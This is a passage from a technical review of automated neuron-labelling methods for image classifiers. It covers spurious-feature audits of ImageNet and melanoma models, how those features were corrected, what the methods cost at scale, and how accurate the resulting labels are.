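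The same audit of a VGG-16 also found neurons for carts and savanna, but none for palm trees, Indian people or watermarks. Relevance was more spread out in this network, where no neuron exceeded 8.0 per cent, compared with a maximum of 60.8 per cent in the ResNet50v2. These figures are each neuron's highest relevance on any test image. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and one unusual photograph could give a neuron a high maximum.

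Relevance is itself an estimate, so Dreyer and colleagues also tested the classifier's behaviour. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images that contained the spurious features but no ox, and compared the "Ox" scores of these images with those of real ox photographs. An AUC of 1 means that every real photograph scored higher than every generated image. For generated images with just one of the features (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), the AUC was above 0.98. For images that combined all three, it fell to 0.91, and "Ox" was among the classifier's top five classes for more than half of them.

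The test also supported the difference the audit found between the two networks. Images of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees affected the ResNet50v2 much more than the VGG-16. When the scene was a savanna instead, the AUC fell below 0.9 for both networks.

A feature can raise the classifier's score a lot even if its AUC is near 1. Suppose that every ox photograph scores 12 and an ordinary street scene scores 0. If adding a palm tree raised the street scene's score to 8, the AUC would still be 1, because 8 is less than 12. The results for single features therefore show that a palm tree alone rarely scores as high as an ox, but they don't measure how much it adds to a scene's score. Comparing generated scenes with and without the palm tree would measure that directly.

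The test comes from *Spurious Features Everywhere* by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), which calls a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. Their example is a bird feeder that a classifier labels "hummingbird". A class's appearance in the top five is weaker evidence than this definition requires, because the classifier may have predicted a different class. Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes without a reference model, by having a person inspect ten candidate features per class. This took about 13 hours, and 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained after a second person checked the results. They confirmed their findings with real photographs from the web that showed a feature without the object.

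### Twenty-six more classes

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the alignment check for 26 other ImageNet classes, using a list of expected concepts for each. Every class had at least one relevant neuron that did not match its list. The unexpected concepts included snow for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum".

How serious this is depends partly on which concepts the auditor lists as expected. For "red fox", the list included "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", and for "pier" it included "open water view". Snow therefore counted as valid for a fox but spurious for a shovel. Both choices are defensible, but a stricter or looser list would change the result. As Neuhaus and colleagues point out, people also use context to become more confident in what they see. The alignment check shows that background features contribute to these classes, but not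 that snow alone would make the classifier predict "shovel".

Labeling mistakes also affect audits. Bouanani and colleagues describe how a neuron for spiderwebs can be labeled "spider" because spiders and webs often appear together. In an audit of a spider class, this neuron would count as valid.

### Auditing a melanoma classifier

The medical case is a more demanding test because Dreyer and colleagues also tried to correct what they found. They trained a VGG-16 with the activation penalty to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions, using the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 close-up photographs. Their reference model was trained on skin lesions.

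Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule, which provided most of the valid concepts:

| Letter | Feature | Example of a concept |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asymmetry | asymmetric lesion |
| B | Border | ragged border |
| C | Colour | blue-white veil |
| D | Diameter | large lesion |
| E | Evolving | crusty surface |

The spurious list covered things that earlier studies had found in such photographs, including hairs, rulers, band-aids, pen marks and reddened skin.

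The classifier had neurons for several of the valid concepts, such as the blue-white veil and irregular streaks for melanoma and regular borders for harmless lesions. It also had neurons for red skin, blue band-aids and ruler scale bars. Red skin and band-aids contributed strongly to the class "other", while scale bars contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

The test set had no melanomas with red skin or band-aids, so a classifier that treated either one as a sign of "other" would lose no accuracy on those images. But in a clinic, a band-aid beside a melanoma could push the prediction towards "other".

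Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. The first was to prune the neurons with spurious labels, 40 of the 512 in the second-to-last layer, without retraining the network. The second was to retrain the network on altered data. They used the top images of the spurious neurons to find and remove training photographs with artefacts. They also pasted artefacts onto random training images, so that an artefact no longer indicated the diagnosis.

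Both corrections improved accuracy on artefact-free test images, especially for melanoma, where the share of cases recognised rose from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. This evidence alone suggests that pruning worked.

Dreyer and colleagues next added artefacts to the clean test images. For rulers and band-aids, they followed *Reveal to Revise* (2023), a framework for finding and correcting spurious behaviour, by cutting the artefacts out of real photographs and overlaying them on others. For red skin, they blended each image with 30 per cent of a uniform reddish colour. Pruning reduced the classifier's sensitivity to the artefacts only slightly, while retraining reduced it greatly. With the red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images still fell by over 20 per cent.

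With only two classes, lower accuracy on non-melanoma images means that the classifier predicted "melanoma" more often when the images had a red tint. This is surprising because the red-skin neurons supported "other". One possible reason is that the tint covers the lesion as well as the skin around it, and a lesion's colour is a legitimate sign of melanoma. If so, the test measured something broader than the behaviour that the red-skin neurons had revealed, and there is no reason to expect that removing those neurons would fix the error.

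### Why removing the component may not remove the behaviour

Even when the test and the labels concern the same artefact, the artefact's effect may be spread over many components. Suppose a band-aid adds 6 to the score for "other". Two neurons labelled "band-aid" contribute 1 each, and 80 other neurons contribute 0.05 each. Pruning the two labelled neurons still leaves 4 of the 6 points. A search for "band-aid" won't find the other 80 neurons if their top images show moles and borders.

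Pruning can also remove too much. If a neuron responds to both band-aids and pale borders, deleting it because of the band-aids removes the information about borders too.

Neuhaus and colleagues avoid the first problem to some extent by removing directions instead of neurons. For each class k, they look at how much every neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to the class score, and use principal component analysis to find combinations of contributions that vary together across the training images. A person marks the combinations that correspond to spurious features. Their method, SpuFix, then subtracts the positive part of each marked combination's contribution α_l(x) from the class score f_k(x):

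f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_{l ∈ S_k} max(α_l(x), 0)

where S_k is the set of marked combinations. A single combination could include all 82 neurons in the band-aid example if their contributions rise and fall together. SpuFix needs no retraining, and Neuhaus and colleagues found that it made ImageNet classifiers less dependent on harmful spurious features, with almost no loss of test accuracy.

Removing individual features can also work. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes with known spurious correlations. It looked for the spurious feature in the circuit behind a prediction, which is the set of connected features that produced it. In one class, this was a feature for graffiti. The paper reports that switching off such features reduced the bias. The result for melanoma may differ because of the networks, how the researchers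 chose what to remove, or how they measured success. The two experiments don't separate these possibilities.

Retraining addresses the cause by changing the data that made the artefact useful for predicting the diagnosis. It can adjust every weight that carried the association, including those in components nobody had labelled. The search still helped, since the spurious neurons' top images showed which photographs to remove. But the retrained network was both trained and tested with pasted artefacts, so its advantage may be smaller for kinds of artefact it has never seen.

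*Reveal to Revise* and its extension, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), treat finding a spurious feature, correcting the network and measuring its remaining sensitivity to that feature as separate steps. The melanoma case shows why the last step is necessary. After pruning, the classifier had no neurons with spurious labels in the layer that Dreyer and colleagues had audited, so auditing that layer again with the same labels would have found nothing wrong.

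## What makes the approach scale, and which costs remain?

Once a researcher has embedded every component of a network, searching and labelling them take almost no work. Most of the work is finding each component's examples beforehand and having a person examine whatever the labels don't explain afterwards.

### Where the savings come from

The approach mainly saves human labour, since nobody has to label the probing images or describe neurons. People still choose the concept set. Adding a phrase to it takes one pass through the reference model's text encoder, and the components' embeddings do not change.

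Searching takes little compute because it only compares vectors. If the embeddings have 512 entries, scoring 2,048 components against a phrase takes about a million multiplications, and scoring 30,000 takes about 15 million. An ordinary laptop can do either in a fraction of a second.

The interpretability scores are cheap too. Clarity depends on every pair of a component's crops, and 30 crops form 435 pairs. Dreyer and colleagues avoid comparing them one by one. They scale the n crop vectors to length 1, take the average r, and compute

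clarity = (n‖r‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

For the four dog crops in the earlier clarity example, ‖r‖² is 144/169, which again gives 0.80.

A better reference model can also replace the old one without any change to the method, as Oikarinen and Weng argued for CLIP-Dissect. In Dreyer and colleagues' user studies, similarity scores from newer and stronger CLIP models agreed better with people's judgements. But vectors from two reference models lie in different spaces, so the new model has to embed all the images and phrases again. Only the studied network's activations and the crops can be reused.

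### Counting the embeddings

At 30 crops each, the 2,048 channels in the last layer of a ResNet-50 need 61,440 reference embeddings, and 30,000 SAE latents need 900,000. CRP fits each crop to one component, so components usually can't share crops, but they can share whole images. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, and embedding each one once is enough for any number of components. CLIP-Dissect always embeds whole images, and SemanticLens does too if the user turns cropping off.

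| | 2,048 channels | 30,000 latents | Ten networks with 2,048 channels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 crops per component | 61,440 | 900,000 | 614,400 |
| Whole validation set | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Even the largest of these numbers is manageable. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026), a paper on annotating insect photographs, reports that the image encoder DINOv2 took 2.74 milliseconds per image on two H100 graphics processors. At that speed, 61,440 crops would take about three minutes, and 900,000 about 41 minutes.

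Making the crops may well take longer than embedding them. The studied network processes the probing dataset once, which gives the activations of all its components. CRP then needs a separate backward pass for each crop, which would be 900,000 passes for 30,000 components with 30 crops each. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that producing and embedding concept examples takes more computation than comparing activation patterns.

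### Captioners and agents

In 2022, Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on the same task, labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 with a Tesla P100 graphics processor:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s |
| Network Dissection | over 4 hours |
| Compositional Explanations, which combines Network Dissection's concepts into formulas | well over 14 hours |

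The five layers have 3,904 channels, so CLIP-Dissect took about 0.06 seconds per channel. A person who spent a minute on each would need 65 hours. Newer hardware would shorten all four times, but MILAN would still have to generate text for every channel. CLIP-Dissect instead compares each channel's activations with a precomputed table.

Several newer methods also generate text for each component, so they aren't limited to a fixed concept set. Describe-and-Dissect captions a neuron's top crops and has a language model condense the captions into a label. LINE runs ten rounds and a summary step for every neuron. In each of these 11 steps, a language model proposes a concept and an image generator draws five pictures of it. That makes 55 new pictures per neuron, or about 113,000 for 2,048 channels and 1.65 million for 30,000 latents.

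MAIA is an agent, a vision-language model that plans its own experiments on a neuron with tools for finding, cropping and editing images. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which compared neuron descriptions, reports that running MAIA with GPT-4o cost about $65 for 100 neurons of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons of a vision transformer. These sums include second attempts for the 10 to 20 neurons in each network that had no description after the first. At the same prices, 2,048 ResNet channels would cost about $1,300, and 30,000 latents would cost between $19,500 and $34,800. These are 2025 prices and may have changed. Open models would have avoided the fee, but those tested in the study could not write working code for MAIA's tools.

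A single call to a large model takes far longer than computing an embedding. In the insect system, the image encoder and an SAE together took 7.26 milliseconds per image, while a multimodal language model took 4.62 seconds per annotation. At that speed, one call per component would take 2.6 hours for 2,048 channels and 38.5 hours for 30,000 latents. An agent would take longer because it makes several calls per component.

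The extra computation has not reliably produced better labels. In *Beyond Top Activations*, people rated labels from MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect below those from CLIP-Dissect on average, although *LINE* did better than CLIP-Dissect on another benchmark. An agent is easier to justify for the few components that a low-compute search or audit has already singled out, especially if the concept set lacks the right phrase.

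Captions can save some of the work because they describe the images and don't depend on the component being interpreted. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the language model Gemma4-12b a list of captioned image patches, each with a latent's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and asks what the latent responds to. To test the explanation, the same model then uses it to predict activations. Many latents can share the captions, but each needs its own explanation and test.

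### SAE latents in transformers

Neurons in vision transformers are often polysemantic, which is the main reason to label 30,000 latents instead of a few thousand neurons. Dreyer and colleagues found these neurons less clear than those in ResNets, and they attribute the difference partly to the negative activations that many transformer layers keep and ResNets set to zero. SemanticLens can embed SAE latents the same way it embeds neurons.

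In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) did this for several CLIP image encoders, using another CLIP model, Mobile-CLIP, as the reference model. They trained an SAE with 30,000 latents on the output of each encoder's last block and took labels from the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. In the encoder ViT-L/14, the latents received 5,363 different labels, while directions found by principal component analysis received fewer than 500. The comparison favours the SAE, since a layer of this width has only 1,024 principal components, which could receive at most 1,024 different labels.

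Training the SAE took longer than all the labelling:

| Encoder | SAE training | Collecting embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 6 hours (V100) | 1.5 hours |
| ViT-L/14 | 16 hours (V100) | 5 hours |
| ViT-H/14 | 12 hours (A100) | 11 hours |

The last column covers ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and every other experiment took less than an hour per encoder. These times are for one layer, and each further layer needs its own SAE. If the SAE for every one of ViT-L/14's 24 blocks took as long to train as the last block's, training them all would take 16 days on one processor.

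Many of the latents were of little use. Only 17,455 of ViT-L/14's 30,000 latents had at least 20 non-zero activations, and most of those had low clarity. Latents that activated more strongly on their top images tended to have higher clarity, with a correlation of 0.75, so a researcher with limited time could start with the strongest.

An SAE also reconstructs the layer's activations only approximately. If the studied network uses information that the SAE fails to reconstruct, searching the latents will not find it.

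In place of CRP, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues estimated the relevance of latent j to an output y from its activation a_j and the gradient:

R_j = a_j · ∂y/∂a_j

This approximates how much y would fall if a_j were zero, and one backward pass gives the values for all the latents on an image. Integrated gradients with ten steps would need about ten passes. The estimate is exact only if y changes linearly as a_j falls to zero. If y were a_j² and a_j were 3, the true drop would be 9, but the formula would give 3 · 6 = 18. On ImageNet images, deleting the latents with the highest estimates lowered CLIP's output much faster than deleting active latents at random, so the approximation was good enough to find influential latents.

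They also used the latents to correct a classifier. They trained a linear classifier for melanoma on the embeddings of WhyLesionCLIP and found that a latent for reddish skin was among the most relevant to "not melanoma". Adding a red tint to the test images lowered the share of melanomas recognised from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent. They then trained a second classifier on embeddings shifted randomly along the latent's direction, and the same tint lowered its share by only about 5 percentage points. This took much less work than retraining a whole network because the image encoder stayed the same.

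### What scales less well

Relevance is harder to reuse than a semantic embedding because it depends on the image and the class. Auditing a new class requires new backward passes, and tracing connections between layers requires many more. CRP would need up to 102,400 backward passes to find what each of 2,048 components depends on in the layer below, using 50 images of one class.

Choosing the concept set is also difficult, even though embedding it is easy. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output neurons of a ResNet-50, for which the class names are the correct answers. Expanding the list from 3,000 to 20,000 common English words raised the average similarity between labels and class names from 0.42 to 0.53, while using only the 1,000 class names raised it to 0.97. For hidden layers, however, nobody knows in advance which terms to include. *LINE* reports that, on average, a quarter of the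 concepts it found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

Specialist fields may also lack a suitable reference model. Dermatology has WhyLesionCLIP, but Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may not work for a network that classifies astronomical images unless someone trains a suitable CLIP-like model. Dreyer and colleagues suggest using the studied network's own embedding space if no reference model exists, but that space, like DINOv2's, could not be searched with words.

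Labelling an early layer takes no more computation per component than labelling a late one, but the results are less dependable, as CLIP-Dissect's errors in the first layer of a ResNet-152 suggest. *LINE*'s main experiments cover only deeper layers, and *Beyond Top Activations* compares methods only on late ones. A method's speed at labelling a whole network can therefore be misleading, because there is less evidence that the labels for early layers are useful.

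Human inspection is the hardest work to eliminate. To find CLIP's failures, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues automatically flagged latents whose relevance to a class was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. People then had to inspect the flagged latents, and they found over 220 failures. If 5 per cent of 30,000 latents each needed a minute of inspection, the work would take 25 hours.

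Checking labels can cost more than producing them. In *Beyond Top Activations*, two paid raters looked at each of 90 images per neuron and marked the ones that matched the label. This cost $0.72 per label, so checking 30,000 labels would cost $21,600. Without large savings, mainly from choosing more informative images, checking the study's 1,000 labels would have cost an estimated $108,000 instead of $720.

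### Beyond image classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues propose applying SemanticLens to text, audio and video, but their experiments use only images. Models that place sound and text, or video and text, in one space already exist. For an audio network, the concept examples would be short recordings. The rest of the procedure could stay the same, though it would still need a way to find the part of a recording that activates a component, as CRP does for images.

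Researchers have demonstrated automatic description for language models. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to explain neurons inside models that process both images and text. GPT-4o receives highlighted images for visual neurons, passages with activations for text neurons, and both kinds of input for neurons that respond to images and text. A text-embedding model can then turn these descriptions into vectors that serve much the same purpose as semantic embeddings. A search for "legal language" could find a feature described as "clauses in contracts", although the two phrases share no words. But each vector represents only what the description mentions, so any omission affects every later search. Each feature also requires at least one call to a language model.

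Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to biological neurons in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, describing in words 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 205 from V4, a later one. They could not show a monkey a million images, so they used *digital twins*, networks trained on recordings to predict each neuron's response. The twins ranked 1.2 million ImageNet images by predicted response, Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the top 15 for each neuron, and a language model summarised the captions in a description. An image generator then made new pictures from the description.

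Lad and colleagues rotated, moved and resized these pictures to suit each neuron. In both areas, the best picture produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images in 96.1 per cent of neurons. Random images with the same adjustments did so in fewer than 9 per cent. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron brought the response below the 5th percentile in 97.6 per cent of the tested neurons in V4, but only 56.6 per cent in V1. All these responses are the twins' predictions, and Lad and colleagues did not test the new pictures on live neurons.

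In a second analysis, closer to SemanticLens, Lad and colleagues embedded each neuron's top images with DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, and checked whether neurons with similar embeddings also had similar predicted activity. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1. When they embedded the captions as text instead, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.51. The captions therefore left out some information relevant to the neurons' activity. The DINOv3 correlations may be partly due to the twins, which build on a pretrained image network and might resemble DINOv3 more than the real neurons do.

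Other studies relate embeddings to whole brain recordings, which is more like Text-to-Concept's translation of a whole layer. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* uses a language model's embeddings of photograph captions to model functional MRI (fMRI) responses to the photographs. It acknowledges that the volunteers, who were doing a memory task, may have been silently captioning the scenes. *Mapping the movie-watching brain with AI-derived semantics* links features rated by a multimodal language model to fMRI recorded during films. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* works in the opposite direction, predicting word embeddings from electrical and magnetic recordings, and its wrong guesses can be close in meaning to the right word. The recordings in all three studies pool the activity of very many neurons, so they can't be used to label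 single ones.

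## How accurate are the explanations?

Nobody knows the correct label for most components, so researchers test labels indirectly. They can check a method's labels on the few neurons whose function they already know, ask people whether a label fits a component's top images, or generate new images from the label and see whether the component responds. Each test misses some kinds of error, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

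### Output neurons

Training pushes each output neuron of a classifier to respond to one class, so the class name is the correct label. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With the class names as the concept set, it gave exactly the right name to 95.0 per cent of the neurons, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. When cosine similarity replaced SoftWPMI as the similarity function, accuracy fell to 15.9 per cent.

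When the concept set is 20,000 common English words, a label often can't match the class name exactly, because a list of single words has no entry for "great white heron". The similarity scores mentioned earlier, 0.53 for this list and 0.97 for the class names, therefore come from mpnet, a text-only model that compares each label with the class name. Network Dissection and MILAN, which also didn't have the class names to choose from, scored 0.30 and 0.28.

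The network, the probing images and the reference model were the same for both concept sets, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.53 comes from the list of words. The longer list lacks many of the right answers and has twenty times as many options.

The results for the ResNet-50 may be slightly optimistic, because Oikarinen and Weng chose some of their settings using the same output neurons. They also tested a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 classes of scene, 267 of which have names that appear in Broden. Using Broden's images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58 per cent of the output neurons for those 267 classes, and Network Dissection 44 per cent, even though only Network Dissection had access to the annotators' labels for the images.

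Output neurons are unusually easy to label because training gives each one a single function that already has a name. A hidden neuron may respond to several things, or to something without a name. A method that fails on output neurons is unlikely to work on hidden ones, but its success on output neurons is a poor guide to how often it labels hidden neurons correctly.

### Changing the probing images

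The output neurons also show how much labels depend on the probing dataset. Oikarinen and Weng kept the network and the 1,000 candidate names fixed and changed only the images:

| Probing dataset | Neurons named correctly |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation set | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | 95.4% |

With ImageNet's images, 95.0 per cent of the neurons got the right label, and with CIFAR-100 at most 46.2 per cent did, so at least 48.8 per cent of the labels must have changed. With Broden, at least 24.5 per cent must have changed. The true numbers are probably higher, because a wrong label can also change into another wrong label.

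Using images from CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect still correctly named 46 of the 118 dog-breed neurons and 22 of the 59 bird neurons. Adding Broden's images to ImageNet's made almost no difference to accuracy. Leaving out relevant images seems to reduce accuracy more than including irrelevant ones.

CLIP-Dissect's labels for hidden neurons varied even in Yan and colleagues' resampling experiment, a milder test in which all the samples came from the same dataset. Researchers who label a hidden layer have no class names to check the labels against, so they may not notice that the probing dataset is unsuitable. They can at least label the output layer with the same images first and check how many class names the method gets right.

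### Rating the top images

For hidden neurons, the most common test is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. Two evaluators did this for 500 randomly chosen neurons that CLIP-Dissect had labelled, 50 from each of five layers in each of two networks. They looked at ten images per neuron and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". Oikarinen and Weng counted these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average was 0.655.

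The answers averaged 0.655, which the paper describes as a good match for 65.5 per cent of the neurons. However, the average doesn't show how many answers were "yes", because each "maybe" counted as 0.5. If every answer had been "maybe", the average would have been 0.5 without a single clear match. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4 per cent of the neurons and opposite answers for only 2.4 per cent. Averages for individual layers ranged from 0.41 to 0.815.

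In a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, three raters per neuron scored the labels from 1 to 5. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57. Randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, close to the neutral score of 3, so 3.57 is less impressive than it looks on its own.

Even careful raters can't detect every error in this test because they see only the images that activate the neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng looked further down the ranking and found that the labels usually fitted images from the top 0.1 per cent of activations, but that many images from the top 1 or 5 per cent were only loosely related to them.

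Oikarinen and colleagues use a neuron that responds only to pets to illustrate the problem. The probing dataset has six photographs, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. *Recall* is the share of activating photographs that fit the label, and *precision* is the share of photographs fitting the label that activate the neuron.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
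|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on pets, rating the top images measures only recall, so the label "animal" does as well as "pet". Raters never see the images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo that fit "animal" but don't activate the neuron. With precision alone, "dog" and "cat" do as well as "pet". Intersection over union accounts for both precision and recall, so only "pet" gets a perfect score.

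Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for these weaknesses by deleting correct concept labels or adding wrong ones, as described earlier for INVERT. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every test. Recall failed because its score never fell when they added wrong labels. Only five measures passed: intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most of the others failed because they work badly for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image out of a thousand, doubling the number of images labelled with it barely changes a measure that depends mostly on the other 998.

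### Generating images from the label

*CoSy* tests a neuron's label without human raters. An image generator, normally Stable Diffusion XL, makes pictures from the label. The studied network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is good, the pictures should activate the neuron more than the photographs do.

Let a stand for the neuron's activation on a control photograph and b for its activation on a generated picture. *CoSy* computes two scores. The first is the AUC, introduced earlier with INVERT, which here is the share of pairs in which b is greater than a. The second is the mean activation difference:

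MAD = (average of b − average of a) / (standard deviation of a)

Suppose the control photographs give activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and two generated pictures give 1.5 and 3. The activation of 3 is higher than all four control activations and the activation of 1.5 is higher than three of them, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The control activations average 1 and the generated pictures' activations average 2.25. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the control activations, 0.82, gives a MAD of about 1.5.

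For output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, the true class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen classes averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The test can therefore distinguish a correct label from a random one, though distinguishing it from a nearly correct one is harder.

Suppose a neuron responds equally to dogs and cats. All the generated pictures of dogs activate it, so "dog" gets an AUC near 1 despite leaving out half of what the neuron responds to. "Pet" would get a lower score if a few of its generated pictures showed hamsters. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this makes tests with generated images favour labels that are too narrow. Both AUC and MAD failed the test in which the researchers deleted correct labels.

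Rating top images and generating new ones therefore work better together. Raters who looked at the top images of the dog-and-cat neuron would notice that "dog" fits only some of them. They might accept "animal", but testing the neuron on generated pictures of bears and flamingos would show that this label is too broad.

The two tests also disagree about early layers. In Oikarinen and Weng's study, evaluators rated the first layer highest on average in both networks, while *CoSy* found that scores were generally lower in the earlier layers of a ResNet-18. Both results can be right. If a neuron's top ten images are all blue, people will accept the label "blue", but a generated picture of a blue object may activate the neuron no more than an ordinary photograph with a lot of sky.

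The choice between AUC and MAD can change which method comes first. *CoSy* compared MILAN, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on hidden neurons from six networks. INVERT had or tied for the highest AUC on five networks, and CLIP-Dissect had the highest MAD on five. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, so it has an advantage when AUC is also the test. MILAN's average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.65, not much better than chance, partly because it produced labels such as "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can't easily draw.

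### SemanticLens, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT

Dreyer and colleagues adapted this test to compare SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw 40 images for every concept in the concept set, not only for the chosen labels. For each neuron, they averaged the activations on each concept's images. If m is the average for the chosen label, and L and H are the lowest and highest averages for any concept in the set, then

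score = (m − L) / (H − L)

Suppose a neuron's average activation is highest, at 8, on the images for "lobster" and lowest, at 0, on those for "sofa". If its average on the images for "crab" is 6, the label "crab" scores 0.75. So an average score of 0.75 across neurons doesn't mean that 75 per cent of the labels are correct. Because the score compares a label only with others in the same set, it can't show whether a label outside the set would fit better.

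The comparison covered the first 200 neurons in the final feature layer of five ImageNet classifiers. It used the 1,000 ImageNet class names, 1,344 concepts from Broden, and 531 from Paco, a dataset of everyday objects with labelled parts and attributes. SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect both used Mobile-CLIP. These are the results for two of the classifiers:

| Network and concept set | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
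|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.754 |
| ResNet50v2, Broden | 0.086 | 0.343 | 0.490 | 0.448 |
| ResNet50v2, Paco | 0.129 | 0.279 | 0.448 | 0.488 |
| VGG13, ImageNet | 0.200 | 0.682 | 0.679 | 0.583 |
| VGG13, Broden | 0.209 | 0.474 | 0.541 | 0.393 |
| VGG13, Paco | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.487 | 0.534 |

CLIP-Dissect scores highest in seven of the 15 combinations of network and concept set, and INVERT and SemanticLens score highest in four each. CLIP-Dissect averages 0.58, SemanticLens 0.54 and INVERT 0.51, compared with 0.16 for random labels. Some of the gaps between methods are small enough that testing another 200 neurons might reverse them.

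The results depend on the concept set more than these averages show. INVERT does best with ImageNet's class names on four of the five networks, CLIP-Dissect does best with Broden's concepts on all five, and SemanticLens does best with Paco's on four. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that cropping helps SemanticLens with Paco because many Paco labels name small parts, such as a mug handle. But a generated photograph of a mug handle will probably show the whole mug, so a neuron that responds to mugs could give "mug handle" a high score too. The probing images also changed with the concept set, so the labels may not be the only cause of the differences.

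SemanticLens's weakest results are for the VGG networks with Broden. The top images of VGG neurons are more varied, so Dreyer and colleagues propose giving lower-ranked images less weight, as CLIP-Dissect does.

Scores in early layers are hard to interpret without the random baseline. With Broden's concepts, SemanticLens scores 0.534 in the first block of the ResNet50v2, but random labels score 0.505 there. In the last block, random labels score 0.086, so a score of 0.534 would be well above chance.

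### Choosing labels with the test itself

A method can score well because it chooses labels in nearly the same way as the test judges them. LINE generates images for each candidate label and keeps the label whose images activate the neuron most. *CoSy* also gives higher scores to labels whose generated images activate the neuron strongly, so LINE has an advantage on that test. On 100 neurons of an ImageNet ResNet-50, *LINE* reports an AUC of 0.97 for its own labels, compared with 0.88 for INVERT, 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect.

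The paper adds a test that uses real rather than generated images. It measures the correlation between a neuron's activations on the images and SigLIP's similarity scores between those images and the label. LINE came first on four of the six combinations of network and training data, so its good results aren't only due to the way it chooses labels. Describe-and-Dissect came first on the two networks trained on scenes, although LINE had the higher AUC on both.

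The correlations were very low, averaging 0.081 for LINE and 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect on the ResNet-50. This may be partly because raw similarity scores are a poor measure of whether a concept is present. The labels may also describe only a small part of each neuron's activity. Oikarinen and Weng found that little of a channel's effect comes from its top 100 images.

Absolute scores from different studies are hard to compare, even when they have the same name. *CoSy* originally reported an AUC of 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.96 for INVERT on the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. *LINE* reports 0.87 and 0.88 for the same layer. The difference is larger than one would expect from the choice of neurons alone, so other details of the experiments probably contributed.

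### Asking people about the components

Dreyer and colleagues recruited over 218 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test SemanticLens's scores for similarity, clarity and polysemanticity. In the similarity study, participants saw three groups of ten image crops, two groups from one neuron and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. In the clarity study, they rated how easily they could see a common theme. In the polysemanticity study, they said how many themes they saw. The computed scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74.

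Human workers found the odd group in 85.6 per cent of cases, while the reference models' embeddings identified it in over 97 per cent. The workers had a financial reason to hurry, so the gap doesn't show that the embeddings are better at this task than a careful person.

Dreyer and colleagues based the correlations on 218 of the 306 results and filtered out the rest. Most of the filtering removed people who did badly on questions with a known answer, which is normal quality control. In the similarity study, they also removed people whose confidence rose as the groups looked more alike. This may have raised the correlation somewhat, because it excluded answers that didn't follow the expected pattern.

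These studies support using embeddings to judge whether a component's images belong together, but they don't test whether its label is accurate. For example, a neuron represented by thirty clear crops of spiderwebs has high clarity whether SemanticLens labels it "spiderweb" or "spider".

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to interpret components without giving them a label. In earlier studies of this kind, participants saw the images that activate a component most and least, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. Colin and colleagues repeated this task but replaced the most activating images with uninformative ones from the middle of the ranking. Participants still did better than the expected 50 per cent, choosing correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer,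 apparently because they could rule out one answer by looking at the least activating images. An earlier study had found the ResNet-50 slightly more interpretable, with 83 per cent correct against 80 for the vision transformer, but the vision transformer's score is further above its baseline.

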